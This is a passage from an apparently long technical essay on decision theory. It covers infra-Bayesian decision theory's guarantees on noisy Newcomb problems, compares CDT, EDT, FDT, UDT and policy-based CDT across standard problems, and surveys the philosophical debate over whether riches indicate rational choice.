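| 1,000 | 98 | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 0.004 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.000999 |

The worst-case loss of both/both is 0.989 for every n, because an agent that follows it never contradicts the forecast. With just two episodes, both/one already has a lower worst-case loss, 0.979. But the model's estimate of what both/one will earn stays far too low for a long time.

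Each false forecast reduces the remaining mass by 1%. After about 100 false forecasts, another one removes more loss than it adds. When n is much larger than 100, the episodes with false forecasts therefore make up only a small part of the run. When n is at least 98,901, even one false forecast lowers the total loss, so the worst case is a predictor that is always right, and the model's loss exactly equals the optimal loss.

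The number of episodes the agent needs depends heavily on ε. The worst-case loss after n episodes is roughly 0.37/(εn) when n is larger than 1/ε and the loss is still well above the optimum. To reach a loss of 0.037, the agent needs about 1,000 episodes if ε is 0.01, but about 100,000 if ε is 0.0001. For any fixed number of episodes, the worst-case loss rises towards 0.999 as ε shrinks to zero. The theorem applies at every positive ε and fails at zero, but an agent with a limited number of episodes would see no sudden change at zero.

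### What the theorem does not guarantee

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. For a particular problem, we can get one from the proof by calculating c, but the resulting bound may be loose. In the noisy problem with ε = 0.01, c is 0.99. With γ = 0.9999, which spreads the weight over roughly 10,000 episodes, the formula from the proof gives an upper bound of about 0.034 on the worst-case loss, but the actual worst-case loss of both/one is about 0.004.

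The theorem also doesn't constrain what the agent does in any particular episode. As γ approaches 1, the weight on the first thousand episodes shrinks to zero, so an agent could take both boxes in all of them and still meet the theorem's conditions.

An agent that plays only once needs the stronger condition that no false forecast leaves π* worse off than a correct one. Counterfactual mugging narrowly meets this condition (0.495 to 0.5). The noisy box does not, because a false forecast costs the agent nearly $1,000,000 and the agent has only a 1% chance of contradicting it.

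Whether a problem meets this stronger condition depends on the scale of the losses, because the scale determines how much a contradiction is worth. Suppose we squeeze all the losses into a range of width x that ends at 1, while a contradiction still counts as 0. A false forecast then can't leave π* worse off if

chance of a contradiction ≥ x × distance between the two outcome distributions.

The distance between the distributions of π* and the forecast policy under ν is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. For both/one and both/both, it is 1, since the two policies have no possible outcome in common. The chance of a contradiction is 0.01, so a range from 0.99 to 1 is narrow enough. On that scale, the worst-case losses in a single episode are about 0.9900 for both/one and 0.9999 for both/both, and the model selects an optimal policy straight away.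 Rescaling doesn't help with a perfect predictor and a full box, where the chance of a contradiction is zero.

The drawback of this solution is that a contradiction now counts as far better than anything that can really happen. This is harmless in the supra-POMDP described here, because a correct forecast is always among the possibilities. But an agent may also hold a hypothesis under which one of its actions is very unlikely, and which leaves out the possibility that the action was forecast. The narrower the range of real losses, the stronger the agent's incentive to take that action merely to contradict the hypothesis.

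The theorem describes the best policies in a single supra-POMDP, but it doesn't give a method for learning which of many hypotheses is true. The regret bounds that *FUNDAMENTALS OF INFRA-BAYESIANISM* lists are for supra-MDPs, which use ordinary sets of distributions with no missing mass and have no hidden state. A supra-POMDP for a Newcombian problem has both missing mass and a hidden forecast. Kosoy acknowledged that no one had proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for this wider class, though she thought one very likely exists.

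### Whether an agent should be able to solve the full-box problem

One objection is that the construction's failure with the full box reflects a general problem. On this view, whoever sets up the model chooses by hand which combinations of forecast and action to rule out, and the result only reflects those choices. If they rule out too little, as they do here, nothing in the theory corrects the mistake.

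Kosoy replies that we shouldn't expect agents to succeed in problems that violate pseudocausality, though she calls this debatable. A learner has to discard a hypothesis when it observes something that would be impossible if the hypothesis were true. If the forecast is both/both and the predictor is perfect, a full box is impossible. An agent that sees one should therefore drop that hypothesis, and then has no reason to follow a plan based on it. With noise, a full box is rare but possible, so the agent can keep the hypothesis and the plan still matters. She proposes making pseudocausality part of the test of whether a decision problem is fair.

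Her argument explains why this model fails, but it doesn't show that every learner would fail. An agent that tries out whole policies, as described earlier, would follow both/one for an episode, find the box full and receive $1,000,000. It would then follow both/both, find the box empty and receive $1,000. If the predictor responds correctly to each policy the agent tries, a few episodes are enough to show which is better. Kosoy accepts that such trial and error is easy to design, but objects that it doesn't use regularities in the world, so the agent has to test every policy separately.

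She has also qualified her claim for infra-Bayesian physicalism, a related theory. She expects an agent under that theory to take one box in the repeated full-box problem, so pseudocausality is not quite the right test of fairness there. But such an agent may still take both boxes in a variant of Newcomb's problem where it first presses button A or button B, and the predictor fills the opaque box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. An agent that intends to press A may regard the version of itself that presses B as a different agent, whose choice nobody can predict. The definition of a policy used here has a similar gap, because it gives an action for every sequence of observations but doesn't specify what the agent would do after departing from its own policy.

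## Which decision theories recommend the optimal policy

A decision theory recommends an action after each possible observation. Together, these actions form a policy, and we can check whether that policy is optimal. The table gives the results for six of the problems worked out so far. The predictor is perfect except in the last row, where it sometimes fills the box for an agent that would take both boxes.

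| Problem | Optimal policy | CDT | EDT | FDT | IBDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | Takes both | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Optimal | Pays | Optimal | Optimal |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay on heads | Refuses | Refuses | Optimal | Optimal |
| Transparent box, predictor considers an empty box | One if empty, both if full | Always takes both | Undefined if empty | Optimal | Optimal |
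| Transparent box, predictor considers a full box | One if full | Always takes both | Undefined if full | Optimal | Ties an optimal policy with a poor one |
| The same, with noise | One if full | Always takes both | Always takes both | Optimal | Optimal after enough episodes |

### Where CDT and EDT go wrong

CDT holds fixed whatever the agent's action can't affect. By the time the agent acts, the predictor has filled the boxes or left them empty, and the coin has landed. Taking both boxes then adds $1,000, and handing Omega $100 gains nothing. CDT recommends the optimal policy in XOR blackmail because the large loss, the termite damage, doesn't depend on the policy. In the other five problems, the large sum depends on how the predictor responds to the policy, and CDT ignores this response.

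EDT conditions on the action and on everything the agent has observed. In Newcomb's problem the agent has observed nothing, so taking one box is still evidence that the million is there. In counterfactual mugging, the agent already knows that the coin landed heads. Given that, paying only loses $100, so EDT recommends refusing. In XOR blackmail, the letter doesn't reveal whether the house has termites, so paying is evidence that there are none, and EDT recommends paying.

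When the box is transparent and the predictor is perfect, EDT may not recommend any action. In one version, the predictor leaves the box empty only if the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. An EDT agent who sees an empty box needs the average payoff among cases in which the box is empty and the agent takes only that box. There are no such cases, so the average is zero divided by zero. The same problem arises with a full box in the other version, where nobody ever sees the million and takes both boxes.

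If the predictor errs once in a million times, both averages now exist. Since the agent can see what is in the boxes, each average is the money it would pick up. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 instead of $0 if the million-dollar box is empty, and $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is full. EDT therefore recommends taking both however rare the errors are, and an agent that follows it almost always finds the million-dollar box empty.

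### Two sequential versions of EDT and one of CDT

One might expect EDT to do better if it treated the agent's whole policy as evidence instead of a single action. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, worked out what this would involve. In their model, an agent alternates between acting and observing, and the world has a hidden state that may influence both the observations and the agent's own actions. The hidden state could be a predictor's forecast, for example. The theories differ in what the agent uses to estimate this state:

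- Action-evidential decision theory uses the history so far and the next action.
- Policy-evidential decision theory uses the history so far and everything the agent would do from now on.
- Sequential CDT uses only the history so far.

The model requires every action to have positive probability in every hidden state, because otherwise an agent couldn't condition on taking it. If the hidden state includes the forecast, this rules out a perfect predictor but allows an almost perfect one.

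The two evidential theories can disagree. In Everitt and colleagues' variant of the smoking lesion problem, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. A policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kitten and takes this plan as evidence that it is healthy, so it sees less reason to pay the doctor. An action-evidential agent can't use that evidence until a kitten appears, so it prefers to see the doctor. If the agent's policy has no bearing on who is infected, the policy-evidential agent forgoes a useful test.

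In the problems in the table, however, the policy-evidential version does no better. It still conditions on the history, and it requires a time-consistent plan, one the agent would still want to follow at every later point. After the letter arrives or the coin lands heads, the agent has only one decision left, so its remaining policy is a single action, and both evidential theories recommend the same one.

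Everitt and colleagues argue that a policy-evidential agent usually couldn't make rain less likely by planning to do something highly improbable if it rained. Once it rained, the agent would prefer to do something else, so the plan would not be time-consistent. The optimal policy for the transparent box is not time-consistent either, because an agent that saw an empty box would prefer to take the $1,000.

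For CDT, choosing a whole policy instead of a single action makes no difference. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on all of the agent's future actions gives the same probabilities for the next observation as intervening on the next action alone. An intervention sets an action without providing evidence about its causes, so future interventions give the agent no evidence about the hidden state.

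A CDT agent may still pay to commit itself to one-boxing. In one example, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that requires it to hand over $2,000 if it takes both boxes. If the prediction comes after the signing, the contract causes the predictor to forecast one-boxing, so the agent signs. Against a perfect predictor, it leaves with $700,000 instead of $1,000. The optimal policy is to take one box without signing, which brings $1,000,000. If the prediction has already happened, the CDT agent doesn't sign, because the contract can no longer affect what is in the box.

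### Updateless and functional decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent decides using the probabilities it had before it observed anything. In Dai's first version, the agent chose only its response to the current observation. In a later version, it chose the whole policy. If the agent's starting probabilities match ν, the later version recommends the optimal policy in every Newcombian problem by definition, because UDT is then the same procedure as calculating the optimum.

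FDT reaches the same policies by a different route. It treats the agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function, which other systems may also compute or predict. The agent draws a causal graph of the world and adds a node for the function's output, with arrows to its own action and to the predictor's forecast. For each available action a, it sets the node to a and works out what follows. Writing x for the agent's observations and o for a possible outcome, the expected utility of a is

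Σ P(o | do(FDT(x) = a)) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes, and "do" means setting the node from outside.

In Newcomb's problem, setting the function's output to "one box" changes both the forecast and the action, so the agent gets $1,000,000. In XOR blackmail, the output doesn't affect whether the house has termites. If the house has termites, the homeowner loses $1,000,000 whichever output she sets. If it doesn't, refusing saves her $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing.

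In counterfactual mugging, the extra node isn't enough to make an agent pay. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the observation x is an input to the function, but the probabilities of outcomes aren't conditional on it. The tails branch therefore keeps its probability of 1/2, and setting the output on heads to "pay" is worth $4,950. If the agent first conditioned on having seen heads, paying would be worth −$100, and it would refuse, even with the same graph.

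The formula sets the function's output for one observation at a time, which can leave the agent stuck with a policy that isn't optimal. In the lamp problem, this happens if the predictor fills the opaque box only when the agent would take one box on both colours. An agent that expects its function to return "both boxes" on one colour then has no reason to change the output on the other. The same problem arises when improving a policy one action at a time. An agent can avoid it by recognising that the function's outputs on the two colours must be the same. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that compares whole policies, which removes the problem and makes FDT almost indistinguishable from UDT.

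### What it means for a function to return something else

A more serious objection concerns the idea of changing a function's output. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett points out that Yudkowsky and Soares don't strictly define "subjunctive dependence", the relation that the arrows in an FDT graph represent. He suggests a definition for them, under which a fact depends subjunctively on its causes. A fact also depends subjunctively on the output of the agent's decision function if it follows logically from that output or is the action that the output produces.

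A function has only one output for a given input. If FDT returns a, the statement that it returns b is therefore a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Barnett uses this to construct a case in which a leads to a better result than b, so FDT should recommend a. But to evaluate b, the agent supposes that FDT returns b, and from this false supposition it can derive that b leads to any outcome, including one better than a's. FDT then recommends b as well.

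Yudkowsky and Soares regard the problem as technical rather than philosophical. They note that people often reason sensibly about mathematical claims whose truth they don't know, and can tell what would follow if a calculation came out differently. Barnett is willing to grant this, since he doesn't hold the lack of a complete account of causation against CDT. He still thinks the need to reason from contradictions suggests that FDT considers the wrong kind of alternative.

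The objection doesn't affect the FDT column of the table, because ν already specifies what happens under each policy. An agent given ν can compare policies without supposing anything impossible. But if nobody supplies ν, an FDT agent would need a theory of impossible suppositions to work out which parts of the world vary with its decision.

### Policy-based CDT

Barnett's own proposal, policy-based causal decision theory (PCDT), keeps CDT's notion of causation but changes what the agent intervenes on. A policy here maps every decision problem to an action. The causal graph has a node for the agent's policy, with one arrow to the agent's action and another to whatever the predictor uses to make its forecast. Setting the policy to one-boxing therefore changes both the forecast and the action, as in FDT. But the graph contains only physical facts and their causes, so supposing that the agent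 has a different policy means supposing something false but not contradictory.

Barnett's PCDT avoids the result of Everitt and colleagues that policies add nothing to CDT. Barnett intervenes on a single earlier cause of both the actions and the forecast, whereas Everitt and colleagues intervene separately on each action the policy prescribes, all of which come after the forecast. The policy has no causal influence on termites or lesions, so PCDT recommends refusing to pay in XOR blackmail and smoking in the smoking lesion. Barnett says there are some observations a PCDT agent must not condition on. In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays if it doesn't condition on the coin and its policy is a cause of Omega's forecast.

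Critics might reply that an agent can choose only an action, not a policy. Barnett answers that a policy is just the collection of an agent's choices, so an agent that can freely choose an action in each decision problem has chosen a policy. Another worry is that PCDT requires an agent to act as though it had made every commitment that would have been sensible. Barnett's example is a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to the buyer, with a $100 discount for anyone who filled in a form last year. Filling in the form was sensible because it would have turned a loss of $50 into a gain of $50, but someone who forgot would lose $50 by joining now.

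The gym case differs from Newcomb's problem because the price depends on a form, not on a forecast of the buyer's policy. In terms of ν, the chance of a discount is the same whatever the buyer would do this year. A buyer who can't remember whether they filled in the form should join only if they think it more likely than not that they did. An agent can accept this reasoning and still take one box in Newcomb's problem.

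A harder question for PCDT is when the agent's policy comes into being. Suppose the predictor reads the agent's DNA at birth, and the DNA is a cause of the policy. Intervening on the policy then cuts the causal arrow from the DNA to the policy and leaves the forecast unchanged, so PCDT recommends taking both boxes. PCDT recommends one-boxing only if the policy comes before the DNA or includes it. Barnett accepts something of this kind when he writes that choosing to one-box also means choosing "to have been" the kind of agent that one-boxes. FDT avoids the question because a mathematical function doesn't come into being at a particular time.

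### CDT for an agent that may be a simulation

Ordinary CDT can also recommend one-boxing if the agent has unusual beliefs about where it is. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by running a simulation of the agent, and the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation or the original. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is the original, taking one box costs it $1,000. As Cooper and colleagues calculate, an agent that gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 gains

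0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

in expectation by taking one box. Even a small suspicion is enough, since one-boxing is better whenever the probability of being the simulation exceeds 1/1001.

The probability that the agent is a simulation is less obvious if the predictor doesn't always run one. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor with 75% accuracy as one that tosses a coin, runs a simulation on tails, and fills the box at random on heads. This gives the problem the structure of Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about an agent that may wake once or twice without knowing which awakening it is in. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and divide it equally between the original and the simulation, so the agent is the simulation with probability 1/4. "Thirders" give equal probability to the original on heads, the original on tails and the simulation, so the agent is the simulation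 with probability 1/3.

Both figures favour one-boxing with the usual sums, but only the thirder's figure always agrees with the optimal policy. With the sure sum raised to $400,000, one-boxing averages $750,000 and two-boxing averages $650,000. A thirder expects to gain 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000, or about $66,667, by one-boxing. A halfer expects 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000, a loss of $50,000, so takes both boxes. The thirder's figure works because it weights each effect of the action in proportion to the expected number of copies of the agent that produce it. There are 1.5 copies on average, and multiplying the thirder's expected gain by 1.5 gives $100,000, the difference between the two policies.

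The same beliefs help with problems in which the agent makes an observation first. Suppose the predictor with the transparent box simulates the agent looking at an empty box, and the agent's policy is to take both boxes whatever it sees. When the agent sees an empty box, it is equally likely to be the original or the simulation. Taking one box costs the original $1,000, but in the simulation it leads the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. The expected gain from taking one box is again $499,500, so a CDT agent would not keep this policy. An agent with the optimal policy sees an empty box only in the simulation, so if it sees one, it can conclude that it is being simulated and take one box.

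### How far this reconciliation extends

Cooper and colleagues ask whether such beliefs can make CDT agree with the optimal policy in general. They use a ratificationist form of CDT, which permits a policy if each of its actions has the best causal consequences for an agent that expects to follow that policy. Whether the two agree depends on how smoothly the predictor's response varies with the policy.

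| Predictor's response | How the agent models it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on a fixed number of sampled actions | Exact simulations of the agent | CDT permits every optimal policy |
| Differentiable | Simulations that match the effect of small changes to the policy | CDT permits every optimal policy |
| Continuous | A series of ever better simulation models | Some permitted policies approach the optimal ones |
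| Discontinuous | No suitable beliefs in some problems | CDT can exclude the only optimal policy |

Under the first condition, the predictor's response must be a polynomial in the policy's probabilities, but a finite number of samples can't produce every polynomial. Suppose a predictor fills the box with probability 4p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing. At p = 0, every sample is two-boxing and the box is certain to be empty, so the predictor must leave the box empty whenever all its samples are two-boxing. That might also happen by chance at p = 1/2, where the formula requires the box to be full with certainty, so no finite number of samples can produce this response.

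For differentiable responses, Cooper and colleagues also give a rule, Generalised Generalised Thirding, that doesn't describe any simulations. The agent assigns some probability to being the predictor's forecast, and this probability is larger when the forecast responds more strongly to the policy. One possible reason to adopt the rule is that an agent should identify with anything certain to behave as it does, even if no one is running a simulation. Otherwise, twins in a prisoner's dilemma could tell themselves apart by the colour of their shoes, and CDT would again recommend defecting.

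The impossibility result for discontinuous responses covers any theory of such beliefs that meets two conditions. First, if an exact copy of the agent may exist, the agent must assign some probability to being that copy and must think that its own action makes the copy more likely to act the same way. Second, the agent must assign zero probability to being in a situation that can't arise under its policy.

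Even when the response is differentiable, CDT with these beliefs permits every optimal policy but can also permit bad ones, so it doesn't always recommend an optimal policy. It permits exactly those policies from which a small shift towards any action would not raise the average payoff to first order. In the prisoner's dilemma with the less decisive twin, Dorothea thinks she is herself with probability 1/7 and one of Theodora's six simulations with probability 6/7. CDT then permits her optimal policy of cooperating with probability 0.883, but also defecting with certainty and even her worst policy, cooperating with probability 0.36.

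In the version where Dorothea takes confusing medication, the same approach gives a unique answer. The square root in Theodora's response rules out an exact simulation model, but the response is differentiable. With one choice of weights, Dorothea thinks she is herself with probability 1/6 and Theodora with probability 5/6. Cooperating lowers her payoff by 2 in the first case and raises it by 0.6 on average in the second, so it is better by 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6 whatever her policy. CDT therefore permits only cooperating with probability 1, which is optimal.

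The probabilities in these calculations are hard to take literally. Dorothea could use other weights, and an agent facing Newcomb's predictor could suppose that the predictor runs ten simulations and ignores nine chosen at random. That would raise the agent's probability of being a simulation from 1/2 to 10/11 without changing which policies CDT permits. The beliefs are better understood as a way of making CDT take the predictor's response into account. A CDT agent that thinks it may be a simulation still believes that it is affecting either the forecast or the final action, but not both, whereas an FDT agent takes its decision to fix both at once.

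### Whether IBDT is a version of FDT that can run

Infra-Bayesian researchers have described IBDT as an approximation to FDT, with the advantage that a learning agent can run it as code. This is a fair description of what the two theories recommend. They agree outright on four of the six problems, and on the noisy box after enough episodes. They differ on the full box with a perfect predictor, where pseudocausality fails. "Approximation" can't mean much more than this agreement, because FDT has no settled mathematical definition to compare IBDT with.

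The claim about code holds in one important respect, because IBDT never requires working out what would follow if a function returned something it doesn't return. It handles false forecasts by removing probability mass, and a program could carry out each step as ordinary arithmetic if the problem is finite.

But a program that has ν can also find FDT's recommendation by comparing policies, as Aryal and colleagues' program did in Newcomb's problem. IBDT's advantage over FDT is that it gives a learning agent a well-defined hypothesis about a predictor, though the agent still has no proven way to learn that hypothesis.

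## What the optimal loss shows about rational choice

CDT reaches the optimal loss in only one of the six problems compared above, the one with the termite letter. Many philosophers accept figures like these and still think CDT is the correct theory of rational choice, because they deny that an agent's average payoff shows whether it chose rationally. Most of the debate concerns Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers usually leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000.

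### The argument from riches

One-boxers sometimes taunt two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" Arif Ahmed and Huw Price defend a more careful version of this argument. They argue that one-boxing has the higher average return and that everyone can see this before choosing, so CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1978) gave what became the standard reply. They argued that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards irrational choices, irrational people will get rich, but this doesn't make their choices rational. The philosopher David Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), writing that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The opaque box is empty by the time a two-boxer chooses,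 so they can only choose between $1,000 and nothing.

Lewis didn't think this reply would convince a one-boxer. The predictor could instead fill the box only for people it expects to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT.

- If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing is strong evidence of a full box, so EDT recommends it.
- If it is two-boxing, then two-boxing is strong evidence of a full box, so EDT recommends that instead.
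- If EDT is indifferent, the predictor never fills the box, and EDT recommends two-boxing for the extra $1,000.

Each case contradicts itself, so there can be no such predictor. A two-boxer can believe that the predictor rewards irrationality, but a one-boxer who accepts EDT can't, because EDT counts a choice as rational if its expected reward is large enough. Lewis concludes that both sides can consistently keep their views, and calls the result a standoff.

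Similarly, no predictor can fill the box for exactly the agents with suboptimal policies, because the million would make their policy the best one. Agents with an optimal policy therefore never have to explain why another policy would have made them richer on average. But this follows from the definition of "optimal", so it can't be evidence that optimal policies are rational.

### Whether the box is a result or an opportunity

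Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, develops the two-boxer's reply with a variant he calls Bluecomb. The day before the choice, an observer looks at the agent and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent appears to have blue eyes. Once a month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue nearly always gets $1,000,000 and Green nearly always gets $1,000. Yet Blue leaves $1,000 behind every month, and Green couldn't have done better. Blue is richer because of better opportunities, despite making worse decisions.

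Wells argues that the wealth of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem reflects their opportunities, just as Blue's wealth reflects the opportunities that come with blue eyes. Suppose the predictor scans brains for a property E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. People with E then usually face a full box, and people without it usually face an empty one.

The method for finding an optimal policy treats these two problems differently. Blue's eyes stay blue whichever policy Blue follows, so ν assigns a full box the same probability under both policies, and two-boxing is optimal. In Newcomb's problem, ν assigns a full box a high probability only under one-boxing. This difference doesn't refute Wells, who holds that an agent has no more control over E at the time of choice than over the colour of its eyes. To infer from the optimal loss which choice is rational, we have to assume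 that the box's contents count as a result of how the agent chooses, not as part of the circumstances in which it chooses.

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. The predictor is right 90% of the time. Erica imagines each of them repeating her choice many times and compares their average winnings. Chloe objects that Erica's series would have many more full boxes than hers, and proposes comparing how the two choices would do in the same series.

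| | Erica's series (90% of boxes full) | Chloe's series (10% of boxes full) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares the top left figure with the bottom right one. These are also the two averages that ν gives. Chloe compares the figures within each column and finds that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in each.

Erica then shows that Chloe's method can make every available choice irrational. In another game, contestants choose between a black door and a white door, and a predictor that is right 80% of the time leaves $100 behind the door it expects them not to choose. Someone who always chooses black averages $20, but would have averaged $80 in the same series by choosing white. The reverse is true of someone who always chooses white, so both choices are irrational by Chloe's method. Comparing policies avoids this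 result. The contestants aren't allowed to toss a coin, and the two remaining policies both average $20, so both are optimal. Chloe eventually concludes that the right sign of rationality is how much wealth an agent creates in the long run, not how much it has.

### Problems in which evidentialists end up poorer

Followers of EDT face the same taunt in other problems. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) reports that Gibbard and Harper used the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem to show this. Both EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes once their contents are visible, so their followers usually get $1,000. Someone who takes only one box, whatever it contains, usually gets $1,000,000. If riches are a sign of rationality, then they are evidence for a rule that both theories reject.

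Frank Arntzenius found a case in which CDT followers do better than EDT followers. In *No Regrets* (2007), he argues that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting a decision, and that EDT violates this principle while CDT doesn't. In his case, as Meacham describes it, a baseball fan can bet on each of ten games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the fan will win it.

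Whether the fan hears that the bet will win or lose, EDT recommends the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1 and a losing bet costs $1 instead of $2. A fan who follows EDT therefore loses $7 on average over the ten games. CDT ignores the announcement, which has no effect on the game, and recommends the Yankees every time, for an average gain of $7.

*Why ain'cha rich?*, by Schwarz, reports and criticises a reply from Ahmed. Ahmed counts an outcome as foreseeable only if the agent can foresee it from the evidence available when choosing. A fan who has just heard that the bet will win can foresee $2 from backing the Red Sox and only $1 from backing the Yankees, so EDT doesn't recommend a foreseeably worse bet. Schwarz objects that this amounts to judging a theory by the expected payoff of each act, conditional on the act and the agent's current evidence. EDT uses the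 same standard, so the argument for EDT now assumes EDT.

Wells describes a case in which the predictor has no influence on the prize. A fair coin toss determines whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which brings no benefit. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay and sets a light as follows.

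| | Forecast: take it for free | Forecast: pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque | Light on | On or off, by coin toss |
| Invoice | On or off, by coin toss | Light off |

Looking at the light is free, but an agent must pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is perfect, each choice has the following expected results, conditional on making it.

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take the box for free |
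|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

An EDT agent that looks at the light will therefore pay for the box whatever it sees. It loses $2,000 on average, because the cheque is still in the box only half the time. The agent can work this out in advance, so it pays the fee to avoid looking, then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free either way and gains $1,000 on average.

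A fair coin determines the box's contents whatever the agent's policy, so Wells concludes that both agents have the same opportunities and that the difference in wealth comes from their decisions. The optimal policy supports his conclusion. Neither payment can improve what is in the box, so no policy averages more than $1,000. CDT achieves this average, while EDT averages $2,000 less.

An evidentialist can answer that the EDT agent would do just as well if it could bind itself at the start to take the box for free. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defend the general principle that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Wells replies that the CDT agent can't bind itself either, and still does better. Meacham rejects the principle because an agent that can bind itself has more options and so faces a different problem, and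 success there doesn't excuse failure in the original problem.

Schwarz traces these disagreements to different views about when two agents face the same choice, and argues that comparing their payoffs is relevant only if they do.

| Two agents face the same choice if they share | Richer in Newcomb's problem | Richer with transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The same information when they choose (Ahmed) | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
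| The same facts outside their control (Schwarz) | Two-boxers | Two-boxers |
| The same problem, whatever they see in the boxes (FDT) | One-boxers | One-boxers |

Schwarz admits that he has no argument for his own standard that an opponent would have to accept, and thinks the same is true of the other two standards. He concludes that arguments from riches "always beg the question" in disputes between decision theories. The objection still partly applies to Wells's case. The EDT agent knows that it would pay for the box after looking, and the CDT agent knows that it wouldn't, so an evidentialist can say that they have different information even before they see the light. The optimal loss uses the standard in the last row of the table, because it averages over everything that might happen to an agent with a given policy, including every observation the agent might make.

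### Which problems are fair tests

For any decision theory, we can imagine someone who punishes its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claims about FDT's success to problems that meet a fairness condition. The agent's beliefs must be accurate, and the outcome must depend only on what the agent does and what it would do in other circumstances, not on how it reaches its decisions.

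A Newcombian problem meets the second part of this condition by definition, because the inputs to ν are a policy and the observations so far. Two agents that would take the same actions after every sequence of observations have the same policy, and therefore the same outcome distribution, even if one uses CDT and the other FDT.

Schwarz describes a dinner that breaks this rule. The host offers a five-star menu to people with a record of endorsing CDT, and a choice of rotten rat meat or stale bread to people with a record of endorsing EDT. If all the guests would order the best dish on any menu, they have the same policy but get different meals, so no single ν describes the dinner for everyone. If we instead wrote a separate ν for each guest and treated the menu as given, every guest would reach the optimal loss for their own menu, and the poor meals wouldn't count against EDT.

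Newcomb's predictor responds to the choice it foresees, whatever theory the agent follows. It fills the box for a follower of CDT who it foresees will misapply the theory and take one box, and leaves it empty for an FDT agent who it foresees will take both. This is a reply to two-boxers who might object that the predictor is like the host, since it leaves an empty box for followers of CDT. Newcomb's problem is therefore fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's condition, which requires equal treatment for agents with the same policy, but unfair by Wells's standard, which requires equal opportunities for agents with different policies. Yudkowsky and Soares's condition rules out one kind of rigged test, but a causalist can accept it and still reject Newcomb's problem as a test of rationality.

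*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* raises a related objection to a method Yudkowsky recommends, which is to look first at which agents leave with the most money and work out from them what is reasonable. Suppose someone pays you whenever you honestly believe the conclusion of a fallacious argument. Being disposed to believe it is profitable, but the reasoning is still fallacious. The fairness condition excludes this example because the payment depends on how you reason, not on what you do. But the condition doesn't answer the underlying objection that a disposition can be worth having even if the acts it leads to aren't rational.

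In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz gives a case where it is unclear what ν should contain. A man is deciding whether to have a child, and he knows that having one would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather live miserably than never have existed. If FDT recommended against having children, he might not exist, so FDT recommends having a child. Schwarz points out that a CDT agent in the same position remains childless and has a much better life.

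We can assign a value of 0 to never existing, 1 to a life with a child and 10 to a childless life. If the father's choice always matches the son's policy, a policy of having a child is worth 1 and a policy of remaining childless is worth 0, so having a child is optimal. If the father would have had a son whatever the son's policy, remaining childless is optimal, at 10 against 1. The father didn't predict his son, so the story alone doesn't imply that the father's choice varies with the son's policy. A defender of FDT has to argue that it varies because both men ran the same procedure. The CDT agent does well here only because its father used a different theory, so it is doubtful that the comparison meets the fairness condition.

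### Whether to pay after the coin lands heads

Counterfactual mugging produces the sharpest conflict between the optimal policy and the best choice at the moment of acting. The optimal policy is to pay Omega $100 if the coin lands heads, although an agent that has seen heads can only lose by paying. Seeing heads doesn't reveal an error in the original calculation, which already gave heads a probability of 1/2.

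The case for paying usually starts from commitment. If the agent could bind itself before the coin toss and Omega's prediction, it should do so according to both CDT and EDT. Schwarz, in the post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, says it is similarly uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction in Newcomb's problem should. But committing in this sense means turning one's later self into an automaton that carries out the plan. An agent that has made no commitment still has to decide after heads.

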